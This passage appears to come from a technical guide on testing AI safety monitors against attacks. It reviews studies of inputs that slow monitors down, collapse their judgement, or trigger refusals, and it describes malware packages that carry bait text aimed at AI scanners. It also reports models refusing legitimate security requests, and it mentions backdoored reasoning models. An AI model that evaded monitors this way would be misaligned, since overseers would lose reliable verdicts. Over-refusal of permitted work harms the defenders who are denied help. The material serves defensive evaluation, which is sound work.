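Small changes in a judge's probability of stopping can greatly change how much it writes. If a judge had the same chance *p* of stopping at every step, it would write 1/*p* tokens on average, and its chance of reaching a limit of *B* tokens would be (1 − *p*)^*B*. With *p* = 1/300, it would write 300 tokens on average and practically never reach a limit of 8,000. With *p* = 1/8,000, it would reach that limit in 37% of calls. Real models don't have a constant chance of stopping, and loops make long outputs more likely. According to research that Zhang and colleagues review, once a model begins to repeat itself, the probability of further repetition rises quickly.

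Manu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on four small, older, open models, all general-purpose. They trained a program to write short openings that lead to long outputs, then ran it 1,000 times against each model with a limit of 16,384 output tokens.

| General-purpose model | Average time, ordinary | Average time, attacked | Stall rate, ordinary | Stall rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
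| Llama-2-7B | 40 s | 289 s | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 49 s | 220 s | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 49 s | 83 s | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 9 s | 53 s | 0% | 0% |

The stall rate alone understates the attack's effect on the last two models. Pythia stalled less often under attack than without it, but its average output nearly doubled. Llama-2-13B-chat never stalled, but it took almost six times as long as usual, which could easily push a guardrail past its time limit.

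Their data on ordinary instructions is just as useful for setting a limit. Without any attack, Phi-3 took a median of 9 seconds to respond to these, but one call in twenty took more than about 64 seconds, and the slowest took 332. An operator who knew only the median would have had little idea how slow the model could be.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The researchers also let them write far beyond their context windows, which a production system might not allow. The results show that such attacks can work, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often a current judge would stall.

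### Needless reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes using thousands of tokens on an easy question. An attacker can trigger this lengthy reasoning without interfering with the stop marker.

Wang, Cao and colleagues did so in *Inducing Overthink* (2026) with problems whose parts don't fit together logically. They ran an automated search against four commercial or large open reasoning models, using only the models' public interfaces. Miao and colleagues tried to make three open models keep doubting and reconsidering their answers. All seven models are general-purpose. The table gives average output lengths on mathematics problems.

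| Model | Source | Ordinary tokens | Tokens under attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 355 | 8,817 | 24.8× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wang and colleagues | 2,889 | 12,147 | 4.2× |
| GPT-o3 | Wang and colleagues | 416 | 1,618 | 3.9× |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Wang and colleagues | 3,618 | 13,007 | 3.6× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Miao and colleagues | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5× |
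| gpt-oss-20b | Miao and colleagues | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8× |
| QwQ-32B | Miao and colleagues | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3× |

Both papers give their largest ratio in the abstract, 26.1 for Wang and colleagues, which compares the longest outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and 31.5 for Miao and colleagues. Most of the other models slowed by a factor of three to eight. The ratios also don't show absolute length. Under attack, Qwen3-Thinking wrote almost as much as the model with the highest ratio, but its own ratio is low, partly because it already wrote 3,618 tokens on ordinary problems.

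Models can overthink even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues also tested them on problems that people had made unanswerable by removing a necessary fact. DeepSeek-R1's average output rose from 355 tokens to 4,323, about half the increase from the automated search. A judge often works with incomplete evidence, such as a cut-off transcript or a command with an unclear purpose. It could plausibly slow down in the same way, though these experiments used mathematics problems and didn't test judges.

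Long outputs also led to missing answers. On a harder set of problems, the smallest model Miao and colleagues tested fell from 92.5% to 16.4% accuracy, mainly because it hit the output length limit before reaching a valid answer. A judge that failed in the same way would return no verdict.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on a whole service. They searched for inputs that require heavy computation from eight general-purpose models, using the models' public interfaces, and the search worked well on seven. It cost about 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran their stress tests on private servers, where a few such inputs a minute increased response times up to 100-fold and reduced throughput to as little as 1% of normal. On one server with four consumer GPUs, each input caused about four minutes of computation. Memory use grew because a model stores intermediate results for every token until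 the call ends. After about 80 inputs, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

These figures include the delay that requests cause one another, so they don't measure how long a single call would take on an idle server. A later section, on limiting the resources one input can use, covers queues and caps. An estimate of the time budget needs to allow for both *a* and *b* rising sharply during an attack.

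The two papers differ on how well inputs built to slow one model also slow others. Li and colleagues built inputs for a small Llama model fine-tuned on data from DeepSeek-R1. Other Llama models produced fewer than 800 tokens in response, but the inputs worked much better on models of other designs fine-tuned on the same data. Wang and colleagues used a small Qwen model to build inputs, which lengthened the average output of four larger models by factors of 2.3 to 8.1.

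The kind of input may explain the difference. Li and colleagues searched for unusual strings of tokens, which probably exploit quirks of a particular model, while Wang and colleagues used readable problems that exploit a tendency most reasoning models share. If so, keeping the choice of model secret gives an operator some protection against unusual token strings but little against readable problems. Fine-tuning a judge on a public data set might also give it the same weaknesses as other models trained on that data.

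### Slowing a monitor directly

Unlike a general-purpose model, a judge is instructed only to assess safety. If someone hides a hard puzzle in a web page, a chatbot might try to solve it, but a judge should treat it as part of the material under review.

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference protects monitors. They tried six earlier slowdown attacks on guardrails built on language models, and none lengthened the output by more than a factor of 1.2. Taken alone, this result would suggest that most research on general-purpose models has little bearing on monitors.

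The researchers then designed an attack that prolongs a guardrail's safety analysis instead of distracting the guardrail from it. They developed the inputs on one open-source guardrail model and used them unchanged on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The guardrails wrote 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual.

At this amplification, the judge in the hypothetical service, which normally writes 300 tokens, would write between 3,900 and 18,900. At the lower end, the verdict would arrive after about 78 seconds. At any amplification above about 27, including the upper end, the judge would be very slow and still give no verdict, because it would stop at its limit of 8,000 tokens.

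Zhou and colleagues also tested complete agent systems. The largest slowdowns they measured were 18-fold for an agent that operates a desktop computer, 36-fold for a programming agent, 131-fold for a web agent and 148-fold for a system of several agents. The agents in the last system shared a guardrail, so one slow review delayed the others. These are peak figures and are a poor guide to a typical attack. The differences between the four systems also suggest that an operator can't apply a number from one set-up to another.

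The attacker in these tests can slow the monitor without access to it by placing text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, a file in a code repository or a message from another agent. The monitor receives that text as part of the agent's history, and if the text stays there, it can slow the review of later actions too. The researchers found that more capable guardrail models could run even longer because they followed the injected structure more closely, so an operator who upgrades the monitor's model should measure its worst-case running time again.

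This is the most direct evidence on how far an input can slow a monitor, and it suggests that results from other settings may understate or overstate the slowdown. A guardrail that withstands attacks designed for chatbots may still fail against one designed for guardrails. The 31.5-fold slowdown of a small model on mathematics problems also doesn't show that a judge built on the same model would slow by that much.

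### Uneven load inside a model

Some attacks slow the reading stage, so they could affect a classifier as well as a judge. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts. A router selects only a few experts for each token, which saves computation. Operators often spread the experts over several GPUs, and the model can't go on to the next layer until the slowest GPU has finished.

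In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found inputs that send most tokens to the same few experts. Their example is Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and selects two for each token. With one expert on each of eight GPUs, an even spread gives each GPU a quarter of the tokens. In the worst case, the router picks the same two experts every time, so two GPUs each process every token, four times as many as with an even spread, while the other six wait.

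In practice, the delay was smaller. On general-purpose models running on eight GPUs, the time to first token rose by 20% to 148%. In the example above, reading 2,000 tokens would take up to 1 second instead of 0.4. That could be too slow for a classifier with a half-second limit, though it hardly matters for a judge that spends 6 seconds writing. Spreading a model over more GPUs generally made the imbalance worse.

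The delay also affects other requests in the same batch, so a monitor that shares a server with other users could slow down because of an input it never judges. Huang and colleagues didn't test monitors, and many classifiers are small enough to run on one GPU without mixture-of-experts layers. Zhang and colleagues list this attack among those that prolong a model's output, but Huang and colleagues measured a delay that comes before the model writes anything.

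### Chains of tool calls and poisoned training

Some judges can use tools, for example to open a file before deciding whether an agent may delete it. One review then consists of several model calls with tool calls between them, and on each call the model reads the results of all earlier steps.

Suppose a judge starts with a 2,000-token input and takes ten steps. At each step it writes 300 tokens and waits 2 seconds for a tool, and its input grows by 1,000 tokens. In all, it reads 65,000 tokens in 13 seconds, writes for 60 seconds and waits for 20. The review takes 93 seconds, although no single step takes much more than 10. A 15-second limit on each call would never stop it, so the time limit has to cover the whole review. Servers can shorten the reading by storing earlier results, but not the writing or the waiting.

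The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes two attacks that make agents take extra steps. LeechHijack makes an agent do extra work for the attacker while its visible output stays normal. CORBA spreads instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, which keeps a group of agents busy with one another's messages. The survey gives no effect sizes for either attack. Both target agents rather than their monitors, but they could still burden a guardrail because it has to review each additional action. If an attack makes an agent take 50 actions instead of 5, the guardrail has ten times as many actions to review, even if each review takes the usual time.

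An attacker who can influence a model's training can also use sponge poisoning, which makes the finished model use more time or energy. Early versions made it harder for hardware to skip unnecessary calculations, and later ones made language models write longer outputs. Zhang and colleagues also list backdoor attacks on reasoning models, in which a hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The survey gives no effect sizes for these attacks either.

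Poisoning is a concern for operators who download a monitor from a public site or fine-tune one on outside data. A model with a backdoor could run at normal speed in every test without the trigger. Average speed on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of how slow such a model can get, and the operator has to rely on limits that hold whatever the model does.

### Setting a worst-case time budget

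The formula can turn these results into a time budget, meaning the longest a review may take and how much the monitor can read and write in that time. The example below is for a reasoning judge used as a guardrail.

1. Decide how long the action can wait. This depends on the work that the guardrail protects. Suppose that an agent's action can wait 30 seconds.

2. Set the maximum input in tokens, as the monitor's own tokeniser counts them. A limit in characters isn't enough, because strange text can produce several times as many tokens as plain English. Here the maximum is 8,000 tokens.

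3. Measure *a* and *b* on the production hardware at its busiest, with inputs close to the maximum length. Use a slow result, such as the value that only one call in a hundred exceeds, because the average hides the calls that matter. Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy use sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten between servers with similar configurations, so published speeds are a poor substitute. Suppose that the slow values are 0.4 milliseconds for *a* and 30 milliseconds for *b*, and that network delays and other overhead add 1 second.

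4. Calculate how many tokens the judge has time to write. Reading takes 0.4 × 8,000 = 3,200 milliseconds, or 3.2 seconds. This leaves 30 − 1 − 3.2 = 25.8 seconds for writing, enough for 860 tokens. Hidden reasoning counts toward this number.

5. Allow for repeated attempts and tool calls. If the calling program tries twice, as the Databricks gateway described earlier does, each attempt has only 15 seconds. After the same overhead and reading time, 10.8 seconds remain, enough for 360 tokens. A judge that uses tools has to fit all its steps into the budget.

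6. Check the limit against ordinary work. If 1% of harmless actions need an analysis of more than 860 tokens, the hypothetical service will have about 1,000 missing verdicts a day from this cause alone, compared with the 200 it has now from all causes.

7. Attack the monitor in a separate test environment, with inputs designed for monitors as well as general-purpose ones. Record the slowest times and the share of calls that end without a verdict. Also check that the server stops computing when the time limit expires, since the calling program may give up on a request while the model continues to write.

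The test in the last step can show that the budget is too small, but it can't rule out a worse input. The operator should therefore calculate the budget from the enforced limits for reading and writing, using the slowest values of *a* and *b* expected under attack. If the worst case is 160 seconds and the action can wait only 30, the operator can shorten the judge's analysis, use a faster model or let a classifier decide. The judge could also run alongside the agent without holding up its actions, but it would then sometimes raise the alarm after the action has finished.

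## Testing whether an input can destroy a monitor's judgement

A time budget guards against late verdicts, but some inputs let a monitor answer on time while removing its ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

Sometimes a damaged monitor writes gibberish or repeats a phrase until it reaches its output limit, and the parser finds no verdict. A program can catch this by checking the form and length of the reply, as long as it doesn't treat unreadable output as a pass. Checking the form can't reveal the damage when the monitor still writes "allow" or "block" in the right place, at its usual speed and perhaps after a fluent analysis, but its answer no longer depends on the action. When Cloudflare's older proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, the fault at least produced a constant score. A monitor that answers almost at random produces a mixture of verdicts that can look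 normal.

The attacker also decides which actions carry the disabling text. If the monitor in the hypothetical service judged everything at random, it would block tens of thousands of harmless actions a day, and users would complain. An attacker who adds the text only to harmful actions avoids this. The monitor still judges the other 99,990 actions as usual, and the operator sees at most a few extra misses, which look like ordinary mistakes. To find the fault, somebody has to add the text to harmless items too, either in a separate test or by sending test items to the live monitor (covered in a later section).

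### Measuring sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how well an observer can pick out a faint signal from noise, offers a suitable measure. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. From these, a tester computes

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

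c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(2%) is about −2.05.

Suppose a monitor gives each item a suspicion score and blocks every item above a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless items, in standard deviations. Bias (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A monitor with a positive c is reluctant to block, and one with a negative c blocks readily. The formulas assume that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real monitors.

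The test has four steps:

1. Run the monitor on harmful and harmless items with known answers.
2. Add the same suspect text to every item in both groups, and run the monitor again.
3. Repeat this with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the length.
4. Calculate d′ and c for each run.

Suppose the monitor normally blocks 95% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones. Then d′ = 1.64 + 2.05 ≈ 3.7, and c = −½ (1.64 − 2.05) ≈ 0.2. The table compares this baseline with two possible results after the tester adds a suspect text. The last column shows how many harmless items the monitor would block if the operator moved its threshold to catch 95% of harmful items again.

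| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | False alarms at 95% hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 2% | 3.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Fooled | 20% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Disabled | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0 | 92% |

The fooled monitor still distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones much better than the disabled monitor does, even though it catches only 20% of harmful items instead of 55%. It is 200 times as likely to block a harmful item as a harmless one, while the disabled monitor is only 1.2 times as likely. The operator could restore the fooled monitor's hit rate by lowering its threshold, which would block many more harmless items, but perhaps a tolerable number. To get the same hit rate from the disabled monitor, the operator would have to block nearly everything that contains the adversarial text.

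The fooled monitor's sensitivity also fell, from a d′ of 3.7 to 2.2. Real attacks will often combine the two effects. No standard value of d′ marks the point where a monitor becomes disabled, but an operator could reasonably choose 1, at which a monitor with no bias is right only 69% of the time.

A monitor that answers "allow" to everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to each count of blocked items and one to each total. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless items, both rates become about 0.25%, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of 2.8. A monitor that guesses also has a d′ of 0, so c is needed to distinguish the two.

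Two hundred items of each kind are enough to detect a collapse. The margin of error on d′ is about 0.5 for the normal monitor and 0.25 for the disabled one, so chance couldn't explain the difference. The same test can't measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because 200 harmless items would usually produce no false alarms. Testers should leave missing verdicts out of both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and report them separately.

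### Inputs that force gibberish

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave the clearest early demonstration of visibly broken output in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. They attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model, using an automated search with full access to the model's internals. One 64-token input raised the average reply from 128 tokens to 6,019. Without the attack, the longest reply in 50 trials was 178 tokens. The model first repeated a phrase, then produced gibberish that didn't end. They also found 16-token inputs that made the model produce its stop marker at once, whatever text came before, so the reply was empty.

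A reasoning judge would return no verdict under either attack, and the three-valued function described earlier would catch both failures. Geiping and colleagues said that a stricter limit on output length would have contained the endless replies.

One attack that would have been worse did not succeed. It was meant to push the numbers inside the model beyond the range that the hardware can represent, which could spoil the replies to every request in the same batch, but the numbers never grew large enough. If someone did find an input that worked, it could also disable a monitor that shares the server.

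These experiments show what an attacker could do to a 2023 model whose internals were public. They didn't involve monitors, and the researchers expected attacks on closed models to require far more resources. The attack that Zhou and colleagues designed for guardrails, described earlier, produced overlong safety analyses rather than gibberish.

### Glitch tokens

Some short strings can confuse a model without any search for an attack. Developers usually build a tokeniser before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text, such as the username of a prolific forum member, may get its own token. If the string hardly appears in the model's training text, the model learns almost nothing about that token. Users call these glitch tokens because they can lead to garbled or unrelated output.

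*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a way to find neglected tokens. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the embeddings of neglected tokens look alike or stay close to zero. Land and Bartolo used these patterns to pick the most suspicious 2% of each model's vocabulary, then prompted the model to repeat each candidate. They confirmed a candidate if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

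A mismatch between the text used to train a tokeniser and the text used to train the model can leave many more tokens under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 of 993 candidate under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same data set as its tokeniser. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text.

The problem persists in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token of ten open models on three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. The models failed at least one task for 12% to 20% of tokens. The paper also cites reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, including a user's account of an endless repetition loop in GPT-6.

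The rise from under 1% to as much as 20% mostly reflects a broader definition, so it is weak evidence that models have got worse. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task, and a monitor can judge a command without knowing how many letters it contains. Failures on practical tasks are more relevant. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models and set three such tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing a name in program code. The models failed at least one of these on 71% of the tokens.

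In one of their examples, a model was asked about a library of website icons and described a fort-building game instead. Adding a space inside the library's name produced the right answer. A monitor could misread the name of a file or software package in the same way. If it misjudged only commands that involve that name, the token would have fooled it rather than disabled it. To test whether a token can disable a monitor, a tester would have to add it to unrelated harmful and harmless items and see whether d′ falls sharply.

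Neither study did this with a monitor. The nearest result is about how models themselves respond to harmful requests. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models responded unsafely to 23.4% of them. After the researchers repaired the tokens, the rate fell to 6.1%.

Their repair replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. It cut the average share of failing tokens from 14.9% to 2.3% and added less than 0.1% to the average response time. A simpler repair, deleting the rules that build the glitch tokens, raised the overall failure rate on both models tested. Tokenisers assemble long tokens from shorter ones, so the deletions also broke many normal tokens. An operator who runs an open monitor can apply the first repair, but has to rebuild the list of replacements after any fine-tuning,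 a step that took up to about two hours on eight GPUs. An operator who rents a monitor through an interface depends on the provider to make the repair.

### Irrelevant text and long transcripts

Ordinary sentences can also disturb a model's reasoning. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added three short texts to 225 mathematics problems: a piece of trivia, some general financial advice and a question that hinted at a wrong number. They had found the texts by attacking an older, weaker model. The texts raised the error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5% to 4.5%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reached an error rate of 8%, about 2.8 times its normal rate.

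Both figures count a problem as failed if any of the three texts led to an error, so the attack had three chances at each problem. A single text at most doubled either model's error rate, and one of the texts had no effect on DeepSeek-R1. Even the combined effect would not come close to disabling a good monitor. If a monitor's misses and false alarms both rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, its d′ would fall from 4.3 to 3.4. The texts also more than doubled the length of the reply in 16% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 33% for the smaller model, so the delay might harm a monitor with a tight time limit more than the errors would.

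Newer models have become steadier on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4.

The invented words made some questions harder and others easier, and these changes partly cancel out in the averages. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.5 lost between 4 and 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 lost up to 26. Another recent model, Mistral Large 3, lost up to 53. The researchers asked each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, then subtracted the change that chance alone would produce.

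The same could happen to a monitor. Its d′ over a large test set might barely change while its verdicts on a few harmful actions switched from "block" to "allow", and an attacker needs only one such action. Testers should therefore also compare the verdicts item by item, running each item several times. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In GPT-4.1, written reasoning cut the loss on the worst tenth of one benchmark from 20 points to 6.

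Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also found almost no overlap between the questions that different models got wrong because of the added text. If monitors behave the same way, a second monitor built on a different model would often be right where the first is wrong. But the researchers used random text, and an attacker could look for text that affects both monitors.

Text that resembles the evidence does more damage than filler. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B fell by 26% when researchers added irrelevant rules to the problems. Adding 600 tokens of plain filler lowered its accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.7%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy from the irrelevant rules. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models write more and do worse as the distracting text becomes more similar to the question.

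A small amount of misleading text may be enough to damage a monitor's judgement. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that, in the long inputs it tested, much of the lost accuracy came from the first tenth of the hard distractors. If this holds for monitors, software that removes most of the misleading text from a transcript might restore little of the monitor's judgement.

All of these experiments used general question answering, mathematics or logic. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests safety monitors directly, using agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on the short ones did not predict the drop.

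An attacker could exploit such a monitor by having the agent do a lot of harmless work before the harmful step. The transcript would contain no strange text for a filter to find. An operator therefore needs to measure d′ at several lengths, up to the longest transcript the monitor accepts, instead of inferring the results for long transcripts from those for short ones. If d′ falls too far beyond some length, the operator can treat longer transcripts as too long to check, so that they produce a missing verdict instead of an unreliable one.

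### Harmless documents that change verdicts

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guardrail may also receive these documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guardrail's verdict. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the verdicts of five guardrails with and without the passages. Three of the guardrails were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open gpt-oss models instructed to act as guardrails.

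When the guardrails judged the questions, 10.9% of verdicts changed on average, with individual guardrails ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails judged answers to these questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the effect. Relevance didn't matter much. Random passages caused somewhat fewer changes than relevant ones for most guardrails, but more for Llama Guard 4 when it judged questions.

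The passages made the guardrails more likely to call any question safe, which lowered their accuracy on harmful questions but raised it on harmless ones. The experiment included 1,569 harmless questions, most of which look harmful at first sight. About 14% of the verdicts on these changed, and two-thirds of the changes were corrections. The results on harmful questions alone therefore don't show that the passages destroyed the guardrails' judgement.

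That is mainly a change in bias. On average, the hit rate fell by about 7 points, and the figures for harmless questions imply that the false-alarm rate fell by about 5. If a guardrail's hit rate fell from 95% to 88% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, d′ would hardly change, from 2.9 to 2.8, while c would rise from −0.2 to 0.2. By this measure, the passages fooled the guardrail slightly but were far from disabling it, and a lower threshold could undo much of the damage.

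Llama Guard 4 may be an exception. Almost a quarter of its verdicts on harmful questions changed, and 90% of those changes were mistakes, so its hit rate fell by about 19 points. It changed fewer verdicts on harmless questions than any of the others. A large fall in hits with little change in false alarms means a loss of sensitivity as well as a change in bias.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first had the gpt-oss models reason for longer. This reduced the share of changed verdicts for the larger model by only 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers, while the smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. They then told the guardrails to ignore the documents. Fewer verdicts changed in most tests, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the changes on harmful questions were mistakes.

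No attacker chose these passages, so the results don't show how much damage the worst passage could do. The guardrails tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The newer general models that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested were steady on average, which gives some reason to expect improvement, but a guardrail fine-tuned for classification may not be as steady.

### Guardrails that answer the prompt

A guardrail built on a language model can also answer a prompt instead of classifying it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten open guardrail models 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Two of the models did this, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material requested, such as scripts for manipulating people.

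Young found these cases with a program that searched for long, conversational responses, and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. Young suggests that they occur because developers often make such guardrails by fine-tuning a chat model as a classifier, and some prompts may bring back the model's original helpful behaviour. The study didn't test this explanation.

Young regards the behaviour as more dangerous than an ordinary miss because the guardrail itself writes harmful content. That would be true if the system showed the guardrail's output to users. Usually only a parser processes that output, and then the main danger is that the guardrail returns no verdict and the calling program lets the prompt through.

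The figures for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also show why missing verdicts need a separate count. It correctly blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%, which implies that about 38% got no readable verdict. It allowed 65.7% of the harmless prompts and blocked 25.7%, which leaves about 9% without a readable verdict. Counting every missing verdict as a mistake gives a hit rate of 49.9%, a false-alarm rate of 34.3% and a d′ of 0.4, which looks like a disabled monitor. Among the readable verdicts, the rates are about 80% and 28%, and d′ is 1.4. The model's judgement on these prompts was mediocre, and its missing verdicts were a separate and perhaps larger problem.

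Changing the instructions didn't fix this in Nemotron-Safety-8B. Young ran it with seven prompt templates, and 13% to 21% of its outputs were unreadable. The other eight guardrails didn't abandon their role in this way, so an operator can avoid the known cases by choosing another model. The study doesn't cover newer or commercial guardrails.

A classifier that returns only a score can't answer the prompt. Operators of reasoning judges can get part of this protection with software that restricts the final output to the words "allow" and "block". But the restriction could hide the fault, because a judge that has begun to answer the user's question must still produce one of the two words, and its choice may have little to do with the action. The log would then contain a possibly random verdict where one used to be missing. An operator who adds this restriction should measure d′ again on the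 inputs that used to produce unreadable output.

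## Handling inputs that make a monitor refuse

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A reasoning judge built on such a model keeps this training, even though its task is only to assess dangerous material. An attacker can therefore try to disable the judge by adding text that looks like a forbidden request.

### Where a refusal comes from

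A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate safety filter that the provider runs alongside it. The model refuses by writing an ordinary reply. The filter checks the input and the output, and cuts off the reply if either looks dangerous, even if the model was analysing the material correctly.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways its interface can turn down a request. The three-valued function described earlier would return MISSING for each, but for different reasons.

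| What turns the request down | What the calling program receives | Reason recorded with MISSING |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Code 200 and an ordinary text reply | "unreadable" |
| The provider's filter | Code 200, the stop reason "refusal", and partial text or none | "refusal" |
| Validation of the input | Code 400 | The type of error |

An operator who watches only error rates will miss the first two cases. In a batch job, even an item that the filter refused comes back with the status "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to discard any partial output, and the three-valued function does this.

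The judge's own instructions can also set off a filter. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a category of refusals for requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Common triggers include a "reasoning" field in JSON output and a scratchpad that the model must fill in before it answers. An operator might well put either into a prompt for a reasoning judge. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

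Models also refuse legitimate security work when nobody is attacking them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, including 34.3% of those about analysing malware but none of those about analysing logs. These figures count vague or deflecting answers as refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

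Those keywords still predicted individual refusals poorly. The researchers trained a classifier to predict refusals from the meaning of the whole request, and it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the security keywords and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. An operator therefore can't expect a word list to find the items that a judge will refuse.

These rates don't measure how often a current judge would refuse, because the students were asking for help rather than a verdict and newer models may behave differently. But they suggest that models refuse more often when the material resembles an attack, which is where a missing verdict does the most harm.

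### The malware case of June 2026

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code they download from public collections such as npm and PyPI. Many teams now have a language model inspect an unfamiliar package before they trust it. In June 2026, the security company JFrog found a package designed to stop that inspection. The package carried a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that had already spread through npm.

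*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the malicious code as ordinary. A large scrambled block unpacked itself and ran when somebody installed the package. Language models are good at flagging this pattern, even when they can't decode the block, so the attacker preceded the code with a long passage that looked like a request for classified material about weapons. According to Cohen, the goal was to get no verdict from the scanner, and the passage never asked it to call the file safe.

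JFrog gave the same file to several models in the ways that people normally use them.

| Model | How JFrog used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode tested, including the chatbot and Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Modes not broken down | Read to the end and identified the malware |
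| Qwen | On a local computer | Read to the end and identified the malware |

Some of the blocked models had already begun to identify the malware. JFrog saw their replies mention the scrambled code and even the planted passage before the filter replaced the analysis with a refusal. A more capable model would not have helped in these cases. Gemini's results also show that operators can't assume a monitor tested through a provider's chatbot will behave the same way through the API.

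JFrog ran these tests itself on one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as providers adjust their filters. The tests also don't show that the malware got past a working scanner, which would depend on whether the calling program treated the refusal as a pass.

Other companies found the same kind of bait in PyPI packages that carried a variant called Hades. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Hades wave hits six PyPI bioinformatics packages* describes a file of about 5.4 megabytes in which the bait filled the first 99 lines and all the working code sat on line 101. The bait was a comment, which the computer skips when running the program. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket also concluded that the text was probably meant to trigger a refusal. Socket's analysis, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Embedding Forbidden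 Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, adds that ordinary detection methods still work and the trick mainly threatens "naive LLM-first triage systems". These reports confirm that the packages contained the bait, but they don't confirm JFrog's results for individual products.

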